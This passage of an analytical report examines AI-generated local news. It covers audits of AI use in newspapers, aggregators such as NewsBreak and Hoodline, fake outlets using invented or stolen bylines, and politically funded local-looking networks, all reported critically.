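With only 100 articles in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about three to 20. The researchers don't report whether the people checking knew which articles Pangram had flagged. If they did, they might have looked harder at those. The researchers also didn't match the articles by newspaper or subject, so if AI articles come disproportionately from papers with few editors, the lack of editors may explain some of the difference. I would be surprised if these problems explained the whole gap of 41 to five, but they could well explain part of it.

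If both groups in the sample are typical, about 4,000 of the fully AI-generated articles that summer contained an error, as did about 8,500 of the human-written ones. An AI-generated article was much more likely to contain an error, but people wrote most of the articles with errors because they wrote 17 times as many articles.

Counting errors also misses vagueness. Russell and colleagues traced the work of ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles and had been publishing since before ChatGPT. Across about 20,000 articles, the flagged share rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025. In a 2019 article about California's Salton Sea, one reporter named the water manager who had spoken at a meeting and gave the meeting's date. A later, flagged article on the same subject referred to "decades of ecological damage". The researchers picked these excerpts, and they chose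 the ten reporters because of their AI use. But a story with no names or dates contains little that a checker could find wrong or that residents could act on.

### What papers tell their readers

The researchers also checked whether 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, mentioned AI. Seven did. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under stated rules, and two banned it. The study's statement that 94% of publishers "did not disclose AI use" is based on these policies. It counts the 186 newspapers without a policy and the two with a ban as not disclosing, and the 12 that allowed AI as disclosing, whether or not the flagged article carried an AI label.

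At the two papers with a ban, either somebody broke the rule or the detector was wrong. The 200 also include mixed articles, where a model may only have tidied the prose, and many editors would not think that needed a label. Publishers also have a motive not to disclose AI use, because readers tend to find news less credible when they learn that AI wrote it.

### Since the summer of 2025

The researchers keep a public dashboard. AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025) records a large revision in June 2026, when they added articles published up to June 12 and rescored everything with a newer version of Pangram. The announcement gives no new overall share, so the headline figure is still 9.1%, which describes a period more than a year ago.

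The share has probably risen, if newspapers have followed the rest of the web. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used a free version of Pangram and found signs of AI authorship on 6.6% of .com pages in samples from the second half of 2025 and 9.4% in 2026. About one percentage point of each figure is likely to be error, since the tool flagged about 1% of pages even before ChatGPT. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share in July 2026 was over a third. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that about half of new online articles are mainly AI-generated (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026). The share in newspapers in 2025 was well below these last two figures.

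### Sites with no newspaper behind them

A sample of newspapers will miss most sites that have never had a newsroom, but the audit did include one, called Argonaut. Every article the researchers collected from it was labeled AI-generated, and they could find no trace of its supposed staff.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tries to count such operations. In May 2023 it knew of 49, which its analysts had found largely by searching for stock phrases that chatbots leave behind, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. By March 2026 the total was 3,006, in 16 languages. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, list four conditions for inclusion:

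- AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content.
- There is strong evidence that people exercise no significant oversight.
- An average reader could assume that journalists write the site.
- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

NewsGuard (2026), announcing a new detection service that same month, gave only three of the conditions and left out the fourth, on oversight. A real small-town paper that ran mostly AI text without saying so could meet those three, but the fourth would keep it off the list if an editor read everything before publication.

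The new service uses Pangram to find candidate sites, which NewsGuard's analysts review, so its count and the newspaper audit depend on the same detector. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers and technology companies. It reports that the total more than doubled in a year and is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. A full year at that rate would have added more sites than the list contains, so the faster pace must be recent. Operators may be launching more sites, or Pangram may be finding old ones that analysts had missed.

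Most of these sites don't appear to be local. NewsGuard describes sites with generic names, such as Times Business News, that publish false stories about brands and celebrities. It links 358 of the 3,006 sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. It doesn't say how many of the sites cover, or pretend to cover, a particular American town.

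An openly automated local newsletter would probably not appear in any of these counts. Medill excludes AI content farms from its list of local outlets, Russell and colleagues sampled newspapers, and NewsGuard leaves out sites that disclose their use of AI. That makes it hard to say how many American towns now have an AI-only news source.

### Do fake local outlets outnumber real ones?

NewsGuard (2024) announced in June that the odds were "better than 50-50" that a website claiming to cover local news was fake. It had counted 1,265 of these fake sites, known as "pink slime," with ties to partisan groups or foreign governments, compared with 1,213 daily newspapers.

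NewsGuard's comparison leaves out weeklies, which are most of America's newspapers. Medill's 2026 count found about 5,400 papers of all kinds. If the 1,265 pink slime sites were added to that count, they would make up about one in five of the total. If they were added to all of the roughly 8,400 outlets in Medill's database, which includes digital sites and broadcasters, they would make up about one in eight. If anything, these shares favor NewsGuard's claim, because the 2026 counts of real outlets reflect two more years of closures.

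Even the comparison with dailies was close. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) noted that the count of 1,213 dailies was already a year old. TechNewsWorld's *‘Pink Slime’ Sites Outnumber Daily Newspapers on the Web* reported that the number of fake sites reached 1,265 after NewsGuard discovered a single network of 167 Russian-run ones, without which there would still have been more dailies than fake sites.

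The count is also a poor measure of AI-generated news because NewsGuard includes these sites based on who is behind them, whether or not a language model writes the text. NewsGuard had already counted 1,202 of them in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT (*Secretly Partisan-Funded Websites Posing as Independent Local News Sites*, 2022).

A count of fake sites doesn't measure how likely people are to see one, because it gives every site the same weight regardless of how many people visit it. The Medill Local News Initiative's *As ‘pink slime’ aims to fill local news vacuum, is anyone reading?* (2023) describes a Stanford study that found little audience for pink slime sites. The initiative's director, Tim Franklin, concluded that running one might be a bad investment. The newspaper audit has a similar limitation, since it gives a weather brief that nobody opened the same weight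 as the week's most-read story.

National ratios can also mislead in the other direction, because the pink slime sites are not spread evenly. Axios found that 45% of them were aimed at swing states. In a county with no newspaper, one such site could be the only one with the county's name on it.

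## How aggregators earn money from towns they do not cover

A company that rewrites other people's reporting can make money from a town too small to pay for a reporter. A reporter may spend two days on a story about one town's water bills, and hardly anyone outside the town will read it. Software can rewrite that story in seconds, and the company can use the same software for hundreds of other towns.

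### The cost of reporting and of rewriting

In this illustrative example, a reporter costs $60,000 a year in pay, benefits and equipment and writes 200 stories, so each story costs $300. The website earns $10 in advertising per thousand page views, so each story needs 30,000 views to cover its cost. In a town of 20,000 residents, that is an average of 1.5 views per resident.

An automated edition for the same town costs 10 cents a day in computing, or about $37 a year. One engineer, at $150,000 a year, runs 400 of these editions, which adds $375 a year per town.

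| Illustrative figures | One reporter | Automated edition |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $60,000 | $412 |
| Page views needed per year | 6,000,000 | 41,200 |
| Page views needed per day | 16,400 | 113 |
| Page views needed per resident per year | 300 | 2 |

A higher advertising rate would lower the number of page views needed to break even in both cases, but the reporter would still need about 146 times as many as the automated edition. The gap widens as the companies expand, because a reporter in the next town would cost another $60,000. The engineer is already on the payroll, so another automated edition adds only the $37 and breaks even at ten page views a day.

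Publishers' own figures support this. 6AM City, a local newsletter company, could spend up to $250,000 on staff to enter a new market, Caribbean Focus reports. The company's automated newsletters cost pennies a day and reach towns as small as 20,000 people, according to Owens. CJR (2026) reports that Patch starts generating a town's newsletter as soon as one person signs up and has nearly a million subscribers in 14,000 communities, an average of about 70 in each.

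Most newspapers have income besides what they earn from page views. At $100 a year, 600 subscribers would pay for the reporter in the example. That is about one household in 13, which many towns could manage, although the paper would also need money for an editor and other expenses. But automated publishers can sell subscriptions too. According to Kennedy, South Shore News, which uses AI to write about government meetings in 19 communities near Boston, has 350 paying subscribers. If each paid $100, the $35,000 would not pay for even one reporter to share among the 19 communities, but it would probably pay for the software many times over.

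### NewsBreak's business

NewsBreak is a free, advertising-funded app and website that picks local and national news based on users' zip codes and interests. The Standard's *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and writes fiction*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation from June 2024, calls it the most downloaded news app in the United States. The company said it had more than 50 million monthly users. Former employees and a 2021 company presentation described these users as mostly women over 45 without college degrees, living in suburban or rural areas. Since most news deserts are rural, NewsBreak may well have many readers there.

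NewsBreak licenses articles from large news organisations, including Reuters, and from smaller publishers. Its operator, Particle Media (2026), told a federal appeals court that it had agreements with hundreds of publisher groups, representing thousands of websites. The app also links to publishers it has no agreement with, and uses AI to rewrite some local news and press releases from the web.

Emmerich Newspapers' *Appellant's Initial Brief* (2025), filed in the same case, describes how NewsBreak collects articles. A program called a crawler visits the websites of both partner and non-partner publishers and copies each page. A second program, the parser, removes whatever NewsBreak considers non-essential. The reader's feed then shows a picture and a snippet of text. If the reader clicks, the publisher's earnings depend on how the full article appears.

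| How the article appears | Where the reader sees it | What the publisher earns |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed copy | On NewsBreak | A share of NewsBreak's advertising revenue |
| Framed page | On the publisher's own page, which opens inside the app | Revenue from its own advertisements, but none from those NewsBreak shows around the page |
| Unlicensed full copy | On NewsBreak | Nothing |
| AI rewrite | On NewsBreak | Nothing, unless an agreement covers it |

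In 2022 NewsBreak used OpenAI's software to write ten stories based on local news sites' reporting, and published them under five invented bylines. Norm Pearlstine, a former executive editor of the Los Angeles Times who was advising the company, wrote in a memo to its chief executive, Jeff Zheng, "I cannot think of a faster way to destroy the NewsBreak brand." NewsBreak told Reuters that this was a limited experiment in three counties and had ended. It denied going behind paywalls and said it had used only publicly visible snippets. But a snippet is a small part of a story, so the model probably had to pad or invent some of the rest.

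NewsBreak began in 2015 as a subsidiary of Yidian, a Chinese news app that Zheng also founded. Yidian gave up its stake in 2019. NewsBreak's main investors are Francisco Partners of San Francisco and IDG Capital of Beijing, and in 2024 about half of its 200 employees worked in China. After the Reuters investigation, three American lawmakers called for more scrutiny of the company, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Lawmakers call for more scrutiny of NewsBreak app over Chinese origins*. Reuters had found no evidence that NewsBreak censored news or favoured the Chinese government.

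### The lawsuits against NewsBreak

Patch accused NewsBreak of republishing its stories without permission or credit, and in 2022 the two companies settled for $1.75 million. NewsBreak said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

A longer dispute involves Emmerich, a chain with more than 26 local publications in Mississippi, Arkansas and Louisiana. Between 2019 and 2021, some people using NewsBreak on Android phones saw full copies of Emmerich's articles on NewsBreak's own servers. NewsBreak blames a software glitch. In August 2022 a federal judge found that these copies were not fair use, the exception in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying. The companies settled that suit. (Reuters dates the settlement to 2021, but that is more likely the year Emmerich sued.)

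Emmerich sued again in 2023 over more than 33,000 articles and later dropped about 27,100 of them from the suit. NewsBreak says Emmerich had no proof of copyright registration for many of the articles in its first complaint. American publishers generally have to register a work before they can sue over it, which adds a cost for a small newsroom.

In July 2025 the district court ruled for Emmerich on the full copies and for NewsBreak on the framed pages. Emmerich appealed on the framed pages and lost. In its August 2026 opinion, the appeals court compared NewsBreak to a switchboard operator (Higginson, 2026, *Emmerich Newspapers, Incorporated v. Particle Media, Incorporated*). The app requests the page, but Emmerich's server sends it, and "one cannot transmit content it does not have". The court also noted that publishers can block framing or put up a paywall.

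Emmerich had also argued that its web addresses identified its articles and their owner, so NewsBreak broke federal law by replacing them with its own. The district court had held that a web address can never count as protected copyright information. The appeals court disagreed, but Loeb & Loeb's *Emmerich Newspapers, Inc. v. Particle Media, Inc* (2026) notes that the appeals court set a standard that is hard to meet. The case has gone back to the district court, which must look at the facts about Emmerich's addresses.

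Another publisher, Comeback Media, is also suing NewsBreak over copyright. A federal court in California let the suit proceed in October 2025 and issued another ruling in February 2026. Goldman (2025), in *Copyright Claims Over Content Syndication Sniping Can Proceed*, called the October decision disturbing because many of the same arguments would apply to search engines.

None of the rulings on Emmerich's claims settles whether an AI rewrite is legal. Copyright protects a story's wording but not its facts, so a publisher has a much weaker claim against someone who takes only the facts. Wyatt Emmerich, the chain's president, told Reuters he worried that aggregators could use AI to rewrite stories slightly, making infringement harder to prove. He said he had already seen this happen.

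### Hoodline

Hoodline started in San Francisco in 2014 as a neighbourhood news site with its own reporters. Impress3 bought it in 2020, and Hoodline has since expanded into a network covering major US cities. In 2023 it began filling its pages with AI-generated articles. In 2024 Gold reported for CNN, in *A national network of local news sites is publishing AI-written articles*, that it was difficult to find an article there that software had not written. Much of the text seemed to come from press releases, social media posts and other news organisations.

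Hoodline published the articles under the names of invented writers, such as Sarah Kim and Jake Rodriguez. For a time it also gave them portraits, apparently AI-generated, and biographies, including one for a "Bay Area Native" called Nina. It later removed the portraits and biographies, put a small "AI" badge beside each name, and had the Internet Archive take down saved copies of the old pages. Hoodline stated on a disclaimer page, linked at the bottom of the site, that AI "may assist in the background".

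Zachary Chen, the chief executive of Impress3, told CNN that editors oversee every article before publication and that the site employs dozens of them. He would not say where they work, but Gazetteer, another San Francisco outlet, had found at least two employees who gave their location as the Philippines. Chen defended the invented names by saying that Hoodline planned to turn them into AI news anchors for short videos, which might explain the names but not Nina's biography.

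Chen also said that Hoodline was profitable, that its traffic had grown twentyfold since the purchase, though he gave no traffic figures, and that the revenue would pay for more human journalists. He pointed to recent original articles about restaurants, shops and events around San Francisco. His main defence was that Hoodline brings local stories to news deserts. But its network is for major cities, where there are plenty of press releases and other outlets' stories to rewrite. Some city neighbourhoods do go uncovered, but such a network is poorly suited to reaching places without a newspaper.

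### Good Daily

Good Daily, which never had a newsroom, was publishing newsletters in 355 towns and cities across 47 states by January 2025. Its founder, Matthew Henderson, was its only employee. Nieman Lab's *The nearly full list of Good Daily’s AI-generated local newsletters* (2025) includes Good Day Walla Walla, Daily Rio Rancho and 31 editions in Texas.

Each newsletter had a local name and its own website, with no notice that it belonged to a national network or that software picked and summarised the stories. The same testimonials, from supposed residents with the same names, appeared on hundreds of sign-up pages. Blum reports in *Reporter exposes network of AI-generated ‘local’ newsletters* that the newsletters also tended to reach people who had never subscribed.

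Good Daily's software depended on local outlets for its text. The Limestone Post reports that in Bloomington, Indiana, those outlets included the Herald-Times, Indiana Public Media and The Bloomingtonian. The newsletter asked readers for donations, sought advertisers, and said it gave money to local nonprofits.

Henderson built the first version so his grandparents could keep up with news from their hometown, according to eBiz Facts' *He Built 350+ AI Local Newsletters*. The Bloomington edition told readers it would save them time finding local news. Saving time is a reasonable defence of the service, since one email is easier to read than several websites, but it doesn't explain why the newsletters hid who made them.

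In July 2025 6AM City bought Good Daily and made Henderson its vice president of engineering. The purchase raised 6AM City's subscriber count from about 1.4 million to nearly 2 million, so Henderson's editions must have averaged about 1,700 subscribers each. If one in ten opened the newsletter on a given day, those opens would exceed the 113 daily page views in the worked example.

6AM City now plans to enter new towns with automated newsletters and wait for each market to mature before investing in staff. This is probably the best argument that automation could lead to more journalists, because the company can find out whether a town has enough readers before it spends $250,000. But 6AM City's newsletters focus on lifestyle and events, and the company said it would remove crime and politics from the Good Daily titles, so even a town that eventually got an editor might get no coverage of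 its council.

### Do aggregators take money from newsrooms?

Techdirt's *Yet Another Company Caught Using ‘AI’ To Quietly Create Fake Journalists* accuses Hoodline of redirecting advertising revenue from outlets that do their own reporting, but gives no figures. In the worked example, a rewrite that took a tenth of a story's readers would cost the newsroom $30, or $6,000 a year if this happened with every story. The aggregator would earn that money at almost no expense. The newsroom would lose nothing, however, if the people who read the rewrite would never have seen the original.

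Emmerich says it received no advertising revenue from NewsBreak, while NewsBreak says it costs Emmerich no advertising revenue. Both claims could be true for framed pages. NewsBreak kept what it earned from the advertisements around the page, but Emmerich's own advertisements still loaded and could earn money from readers the app had sent. The full copies are harder to defend, because people who read them there never reached Emmerich's site.

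The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' association that supported Emmerich in court, objected that framed pages had no visible links back to the publisher's website. NewsBreak replied that the publisher's domain name was visible at the top of the screen. It also said it was the fourth-largest source of referrals to news sites, behind services such as Google and Facebook. But that ranking doesn't show how many readers NewsBreak sends, which could be far fewer than the larger services send.

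NewsBreak stopped linking to Emmerich's papers in 2021, so the change in their traffic could help test these claims. Traffic should have fallen if the app had mostly been sending them readers, and risen if it had been keeping readers on the app. Comparing that change with traffic at similar papers that NewsBreak still linked to would give better evidence of the app's effect on publishers than anything either side told the appeals court.

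The Limestone Post concluded that Good Daily appeared to bring very little advertising money or extra traffic to Bloomington's newsrooms. This is one publication's judgement about one city, and it does not show that those newsrooms lost money or traffic. NewsBreak's licensed partners do receive money, so not every aggregator is purely a drain on local journalism.

Automated services reach some places nobody else serves, but AI publishers also go where reporters already work. Patch's newsletters alone reach more than twice as many communities as there are newspapers in the country. Lexington, Massachusetts, has a working newsroom, the Lexington Observer, and one of its reporters counted four AI networks covering the town, Kennedy writes. In *A nonprofit news outlet in Chicago's suburbs sues an AI competitor*, Kennedy (2026) reports that the Record North Shore, a nonprofit newsroom that covers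 eight communities, is suing Surround Sound Media for copyright infringement. Surround Sound uses AI to produce about 175 local outlets. The newsroom says that one of them republished its reporting and photographs, and it wants up to $25,000 for each incident.

Another company, Nota, set up automated sites for news deserts. It closed them after investigations found dozens of cases in which the sites had copied reporting, quotations or photographs from local journalists without credit, according to Local News Industry Pulse's *AI company that plagiarized local journalism shuts down*.

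### Who pays for checking

The reporter in the worked example earns about $30 an hour, so a 20-minute phone call to check a fact costs $10. An automated edition with 300 page views a day earns $3 a day. The call would use up more than three days' revenue, and the edition would earn the same from advertisements without it.

Advertisers don't pay newspapers or aggregators according to how many facts they verify. But a small-town paper sells to the same few thousand people every week, and they notice when it gets the time of a funeral wrong. A national app can annoy a whole town and lose only a tiny fraction of its users. Lawsuits and bad publicity give the company behind it some reason to be careful, though they usually come after the mistake.

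In early 2024 Food to Power, a Colorado food bank, had to turn people away on three occasions because NewsBreak had given the wrong times for its food distributions. The food bank complained by email on January 30 and told Reuters that it got no reply. NewsBreak later removed the articles and said that the mistakes came from the charities' own web pages. If so, the software may have copied its source accurately, and somebody would have had to call the food bank to find the error. In March, after this and a false story about a Christmas shooting in New Jersey, NewsBreak added a notice that its content "may not always be error-free", which costs much less than checking stories by phone.

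Aggregators also depend on newsrooms that most of them don't pay. Each one gains from having local reporters in a town, but if it paid for a reporter, its competitors could rewrite that reporter's stories too. NewsBreak's revenue-sharing agreements partly address this, but a closed paper has no new stories to license.

In Bloomington, Good Daily's software could draw on several outlets, and a disagreement between them could have exposed a mistake. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued by Mississippi Newspaper Chain Emmerich* (2026) reports that Emmerich, which sued the two companies in October 2026 over the use of its articles to build their chatbots, says no one else covers local news in most of its markets. An aggregator in those markets has only one local report to rewrite, so it can't check that report against another. If the Emmerich paper closed, the software would still have press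 releases and the sheriff's Facebook page, and the automated edition could come out every morning at the same cost.

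## Sites that use a local name to sell something else

In the worked example above, an automated edition funded by advertising needs a little over a hundred page views a day. Some sites with local names get far fewer but are still useful to their owners, because the owners are selling something other than news, such as better search results for a client or friendly coverage for a candidate. Owners rarely disclose this, so the evidence comes mostly from reporters who traced particular sites to the people behind them.

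### The South Florida Standard

In the spring of 2026, the South Florida Standard was publishing three stories a day, including weekends, and four on Easter Sunday. Its operators had used AI to invent its staff, including the editor-in-chief, Sofia Delgado, described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. The staff had AI-generated portraits and biographies full of South Florida clichés. A few of the invented reporters had social media profiles, all created in early 2026, with no posts or followers. Kate Payne of the Florida Trib, a statewide news site, investigated the Standard with the podcast Question Everything, and their findings appear in WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026).

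The stories were often real news, covering the breakdown of state budget talks, deaths at state mental hospitals, and federal health workers who quit rather than go to Guantanamo Bay. Journalists at other outlets had done the reporting, and the Standard's operators ran their articles through AI and republished them. Much of the text seems to have come from Florida Politics, a site that political insiders in the state read closely. The operators said they had not meant to plagiarise. Copying by AI bots can harm a newsroom even if nobody reads the rewritten articles. Peter Schorsch, who publishes Florida Politics, said the bots sometimes copy so many of his pages at once that his own readers can't get in.

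Casey Frechette, a journalism professor at the University of South Florida and a former web developer, examined the site's source code for the Trib. The Charleston Sentinel in South Carolina and the San Francisco Download in California used the same code, and Frechette was "99% confident" that one operator managed all three. The code also contained links to The Discoverability Company, a Philadelphia firm that manages people's online reputations. Its founder, Drew Chapin, is a former startup chief executive who pleaded guilty in 2021 to defrauding investors.

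Chapin explained the firm's approach in a webinar for people with white-collar convictions. He said a client usually can't get an old news story removed. His advice was to "bury it" by publishing enough new pages under the same name to push it off the first page of Google results.

That may explain why at least nine "reporters" on the three sites had the same names as people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The motoring writer shared a name with a person convicted of selling Ferraris that did not exist. At times in 2023, every reporter on the San Francisco Download's homepage had the name of someone convicted of fraud, and one of the reporters was called Drew Chapin. Some reporters also had personal websites that described them as staff of these outlets, with markers in the code that led back to Chapin's firm. An employer who searched for one of these names might have found a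 journalist's portfolio before the conviction.

Before Chapin came forward, the site's administrators told the Trib by email that AI had generated the names at random and that any match with real people was a coincidence. That is very hard to believe, given that there were nine matches and Chapin's own name was on the homepage. But the investigation did not establish that any of the other people paid for these pages or knew about them, and Chapin would not confirm or deny having particular clients.

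The administrators also said they planned to raise the site's search ranking and sell it to a domain investor. Chapin later described it as a six-month "experiment" in how unwanted search results keep their rankings, although archived pages show that at least one of the sites dated to 2023. Both accounts could be true, because a site that ranks well can help bury other results and is also worth more to a buyer.

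Reader traffic was clearly not paying for the network. Chapin said he had set up 17 sites, which produced more than 3,500 pages and drew more than 44,000 visitors, or about 13 visitors a page. At an illustrative $10 per thousand visits, the whole network would have earned about $440, roughly the annual cost of running one automated edition in the worked example. If every visitor had opened five pages, it would still have earned only $2,200. These are Chapin's own figures, but he had little reason to understate his sites' traffic, except perhaps to play down the harm.

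These sites are also so cheap to set up that they are worth trying even if they will probably fail. Chapin used a $10 domain name and a short prompt to show a reporter how an AI assistant could produce a new "local news" site in 15 minutes, with a mission statement, a masthead, invented staff and a batch of articles. Seventeen domain names at that price would cost $170.

Chapin said the effort hadn't worked very well because search engines could tell a fake outlet from the New York Times. The traffic figures are consistent with that but don't prove it, because a page meant to fill one place in the search results for one person's name doesn't need many visitors. The Trib did not report how the nine names ranked.

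After the Trib began asking questions, the administrators removed the staff biographies and then took the site offline. Payne (2026) reported in *How we cracked the code on an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* that by September the site's web address led visitors to the Trib's investigation. Chapin never gave the Trib a full list of the 17.

### Dead newspapers with live websites

A closed newspaper's web address may already have the standing with search engines and residents that a new site has to earn. The Ashland Daily Tidings, founded in southern Oregon in 1876, closed in 2023, and its owner let the address go inactive. Almost immediately, a new Daily Tidings with eight contributors appeared there. Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) looked into the contributors after its reporters noticed their stories on the site, and InvestigateWest's *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism*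 reprints what OPB found.

One contributor, Joe Minihane, had apparently travelled more than 1,200 miles in his first month to write ten stories, and had eaten at 15 restaurants in the town of Roseburg. The real Minihane is a travel writer in Britain who has visited Oregon once, on holiday in Portland. Two other names belonged to correspondents for the Daily Mail in London. Three journalists told OPB they hadn't known the site was using their names or pictures. Nobody at the Daily Tidings answered OPB's messages, but after OPB started contacting the supposed staff, more than half of them disappeared from the contributors' page and other names replaced theirs on existing stories.

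The articles came from OPB, the Oregonian, Willamette Week and other Oregon newsrooms, with new headlines and slightly different sentences. *Southern Oregon newspaper taken over by AI* (Van Wing, 2024) introduces a radio interview with Ryan Haas, the OPB editor who led the investigation. Haas said the operators had probably used an AI "spinner", software that rewrites an article enough to hide the copying from anyone who searches for the original sentences. He found the results clumsy but said they generally told the story. A resident could have learned something true from them, but could not have reached the person who knew where the facts came from.

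The operators said on the site that Difference Media had bought the paper in 2021. Difference Media promotes Christian music in Texas, and its representative told OPB that it owned no newspapers. Steve Saslow, who owned the Daily Tidings until it closed, still has the trademark. His lawyers thought the operators were abroad, probably in China, and warned that he could spend $100,000 looking for them and find nobody, so he decided not to look.

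Unlike Chapin's network, this site seems to have been after advertising money. Haas estimated that it published 250 to 400 articles a month and likely earned two or three dollars per thousand views. At the higher rate, 400 articles would earn $1,200 a month if each got 1,000 views, but only about $16 if each got 13, as in Chapin's network. OPB could not find out which figure is closer. It sent its evidence to Google, which removed its advertisements from the pages it judged to break its rules. On December 2, 2024, the front page was still showing Google advertisements.

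The old paper's name fooled some people. A man who had moved to Ashland from California told Haas that he'd seen Daily Tidings delivery boxes all over town and assumed the website was genuine. Ashland did have a real newsroom, a nonprofit called Ashland News run by Bert Etling, a former editor of the Daily Tidings. It had about 4,750 newsletter subscribers, more than three times as many as subscribed to the Tidings when he was editor. The fake Tidings site was also copying stories by Etling's reporters.

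Minihane had lost a web address of his own earlier that year, when he didn't renew it. Whoever took it over filled the site with praise for his writing and hid links in the text to a service that sells essays to high school students. Chapin was attempting the same trade in search rankings, but the new operator of Minihane's site started with an address a working journalist had already established.

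A zombie site in New Jersey used the names of real reporters who had worked for its papers. The site, centraljersey.com, has carried several regional titles, including the Princeton Packet, a weekly founded in 1786. In *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, an investigation for the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn, Binswanger and Comber-Wilen (2026) found at least three journalists credited with recent articles there that they had not written. The site credited Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who left almost four years ago, with an October 2026 story about whether Lionel Messi was attending a football awards ceremony. It credited Andrew Martins, who last wrote for the papers in 2018, with a July 2026 story about a 1,150-point fall in the Dow Jones. Many people search for both subjects, though neither has much to do with central New Jersey.

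The author pages also had false photographs. The portrait of Ken Downey Jr., who left nearly seven years ago, showed a different man of about the same age in similar glasses, though Downey called the biography beside it fairly accurate. For Mark Rosman, an older white man, the site showed a younger Black man. Anyone who looked Downey up would have found that he was a real journalist, which makes a real person's identity more convincing than an invented one like Delgado's. Using a real name also puts its owner at risk, since Martins was looking for work when an article he hadn't written appeared under his name.

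Martins has won four New Jersey Press Association awards, but he could not find any of the winning articles on the site. Most of his other work there was gone too. Like the old minutes in the crossing gate case, a news archive lets reporters and residents look up what officials promised years ago.

Billy Penn also spent months watching three other sites in the area: the Northeast Times, the Lower Bucks Times and the South Philly Review. The evidence that centraljersey.com misused bylines is very strong, since the people named say they didn't write the articles. There is weaker evidence that a language model wrote them. A template or a badly paid freelancer could also have produced a short item on the Dow Jones, and Binswanger and Comber-Wilen say only that the sites may be using AI.

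Axios' *Philadelphia Weekly lives on as a "zombie" site* (2023) reported an earlier case in Philadelphia. Paradise Media, a digital marketing company based in Puerto Rico, had bought Philadelphia Weekly, an alternative paper, about two years before. The site now mixed advice about escort services with lists of the best local dentists, thrift stores and cheesesteaks. In this case, the new owner kept decades of old articles online. That may be good business as well as a public service, because other websites link to old articles, and search engines treat those links as a sign that a site is worth showing.

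Some owners of old news sites do make their money from large audiences. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which bought legitimate news sites and turned them into AI content farms. The brothers say they get 50 million page views a month. At three dollars per thousand views, that would bring in $150,000 a month, but no small town could supply that much traffic.

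### Political money

Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist at Yale, told the Trib that sites like the South Florida Standard also have "obvious political uses". A campaign that needs good publicity can pay the owner to run a favorable article. Both American parties have had networks that work roughly like this.

The largest of these networks is Metric Media, which Brian Timpone and Bradley Cameron launched before the 2020 election and grew to nearly 1,300 local-looking sites. In *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* (2024), the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, used campaign finance records and nonprofits' tax returns to add up payments to the group of companies behind the network during 2021 and 2022. Political action committees (PACs) raise and spend money on elections.

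| Who paid | Amount | Purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| Two PACs and a nonprofit backed by Richard Uihlein, a shipping-supplies magnate | $7.5 million | Research, consulting, websites, robocalls, text messages |
| Metric Media Foundation | Nearly $5 million | Publishing and distribution |
| Two other nonprofits | $1.3 million | Marketing and public relations |
| Saving Arizona PAC, funded largely by the investor Peter Thiel | $240,000 | Consulting, printing and postage |
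| Defend Texas Liberty PAC, funded largely by the oil billionaire Tim Dunn | $57,075 | |

The $14 million total includes more than spending on local news coverage. Nearly $5 million of it came from the Metric Media Foundation, a nonprofit that belongs to the network, and went to the network's own companies. The Tow Center could trace the source of only a little of the foundation's money, from earlier years. About a third of the $14 million paid for "research & consulting" from a single company, and some of the rest paid for services such as robocalls, which campaigns buy whether or not they want news articles.

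Still, even the smaller sums are much more than the sites could plausibly have earned from readers. The foundation's payments for publishing come to roughly $1,800 per site per year. To earn that from advertising at $10 per thousand views, each of the 1,300 sites would have needed about 500 views a day.

It is less clear whether the customers got what they wanted. The Tow Center names three candidates these PACs backed in 2022 (for governor of Illinois, senator from Arizona and governor of Texas), and all three lost. The network also mailed printed newspapers to people who never visited its websites. In July 2023, before an Ohio referendum connected with abortion rights, one of these papers called the opposing side "communists" and attributed a fake statement to a group campaigning against the measure.

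One of the network's companies did work that resembles reporting when it sent hundreds of public records requests to county offices for voter data, a tedious job that content farms don't bother with. But it did so for two organisations that were trying to show problems with American elections. One of them, a think tank staffed by former Trump officials, used the data in reports claiming that the number of ballots didn't match the number of voters. Election officials and experts told the Associated Press that the first report had failed to allow for people moving house. A newsroom can make the same mistake, but it has less reason to want a particular answer before the records arrive.

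On the Democratic side, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* found at least 51 sites in battleground states ahead of the 2022 midterms, with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald. A Florida company, Local Report, ran the sites, which mixed aggregated local news and short pieces about sports teams with articles that praised Democratic candidates and attacked their opponents. Six writers from the American Independent, a progressive outlet founded by the Democratic operative David Brock, had contributed to most or all of the sites.

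The American Independent's executive editor called this a "co-publishing agreement" and would not say who controlled the content. Both organisations said they were giving communities fact-based local news, and the editor added that disinformation grows where local outlets close. That is a reasonable argument for starting a local newsroom, but it doesn't justify leaving readers to work out from the masthead that a partisan Washington outlet is involved.

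Local Report bought no digital advertising for its stories, and apparently didn't need to, because the Democratic parties of Georgia and Michigan, among others, used them in their own messages. Quoting a local-sounding newspaper carries more weight than quoting the campaign. A reporter at the Columbus Ledger-Enquirer accused one of the sites of copying his work on Georgia's abortion ban. Stacey Abrams, the Democratic candidate for governor, had shared the site's version, and later deleted her post and linked to the original.

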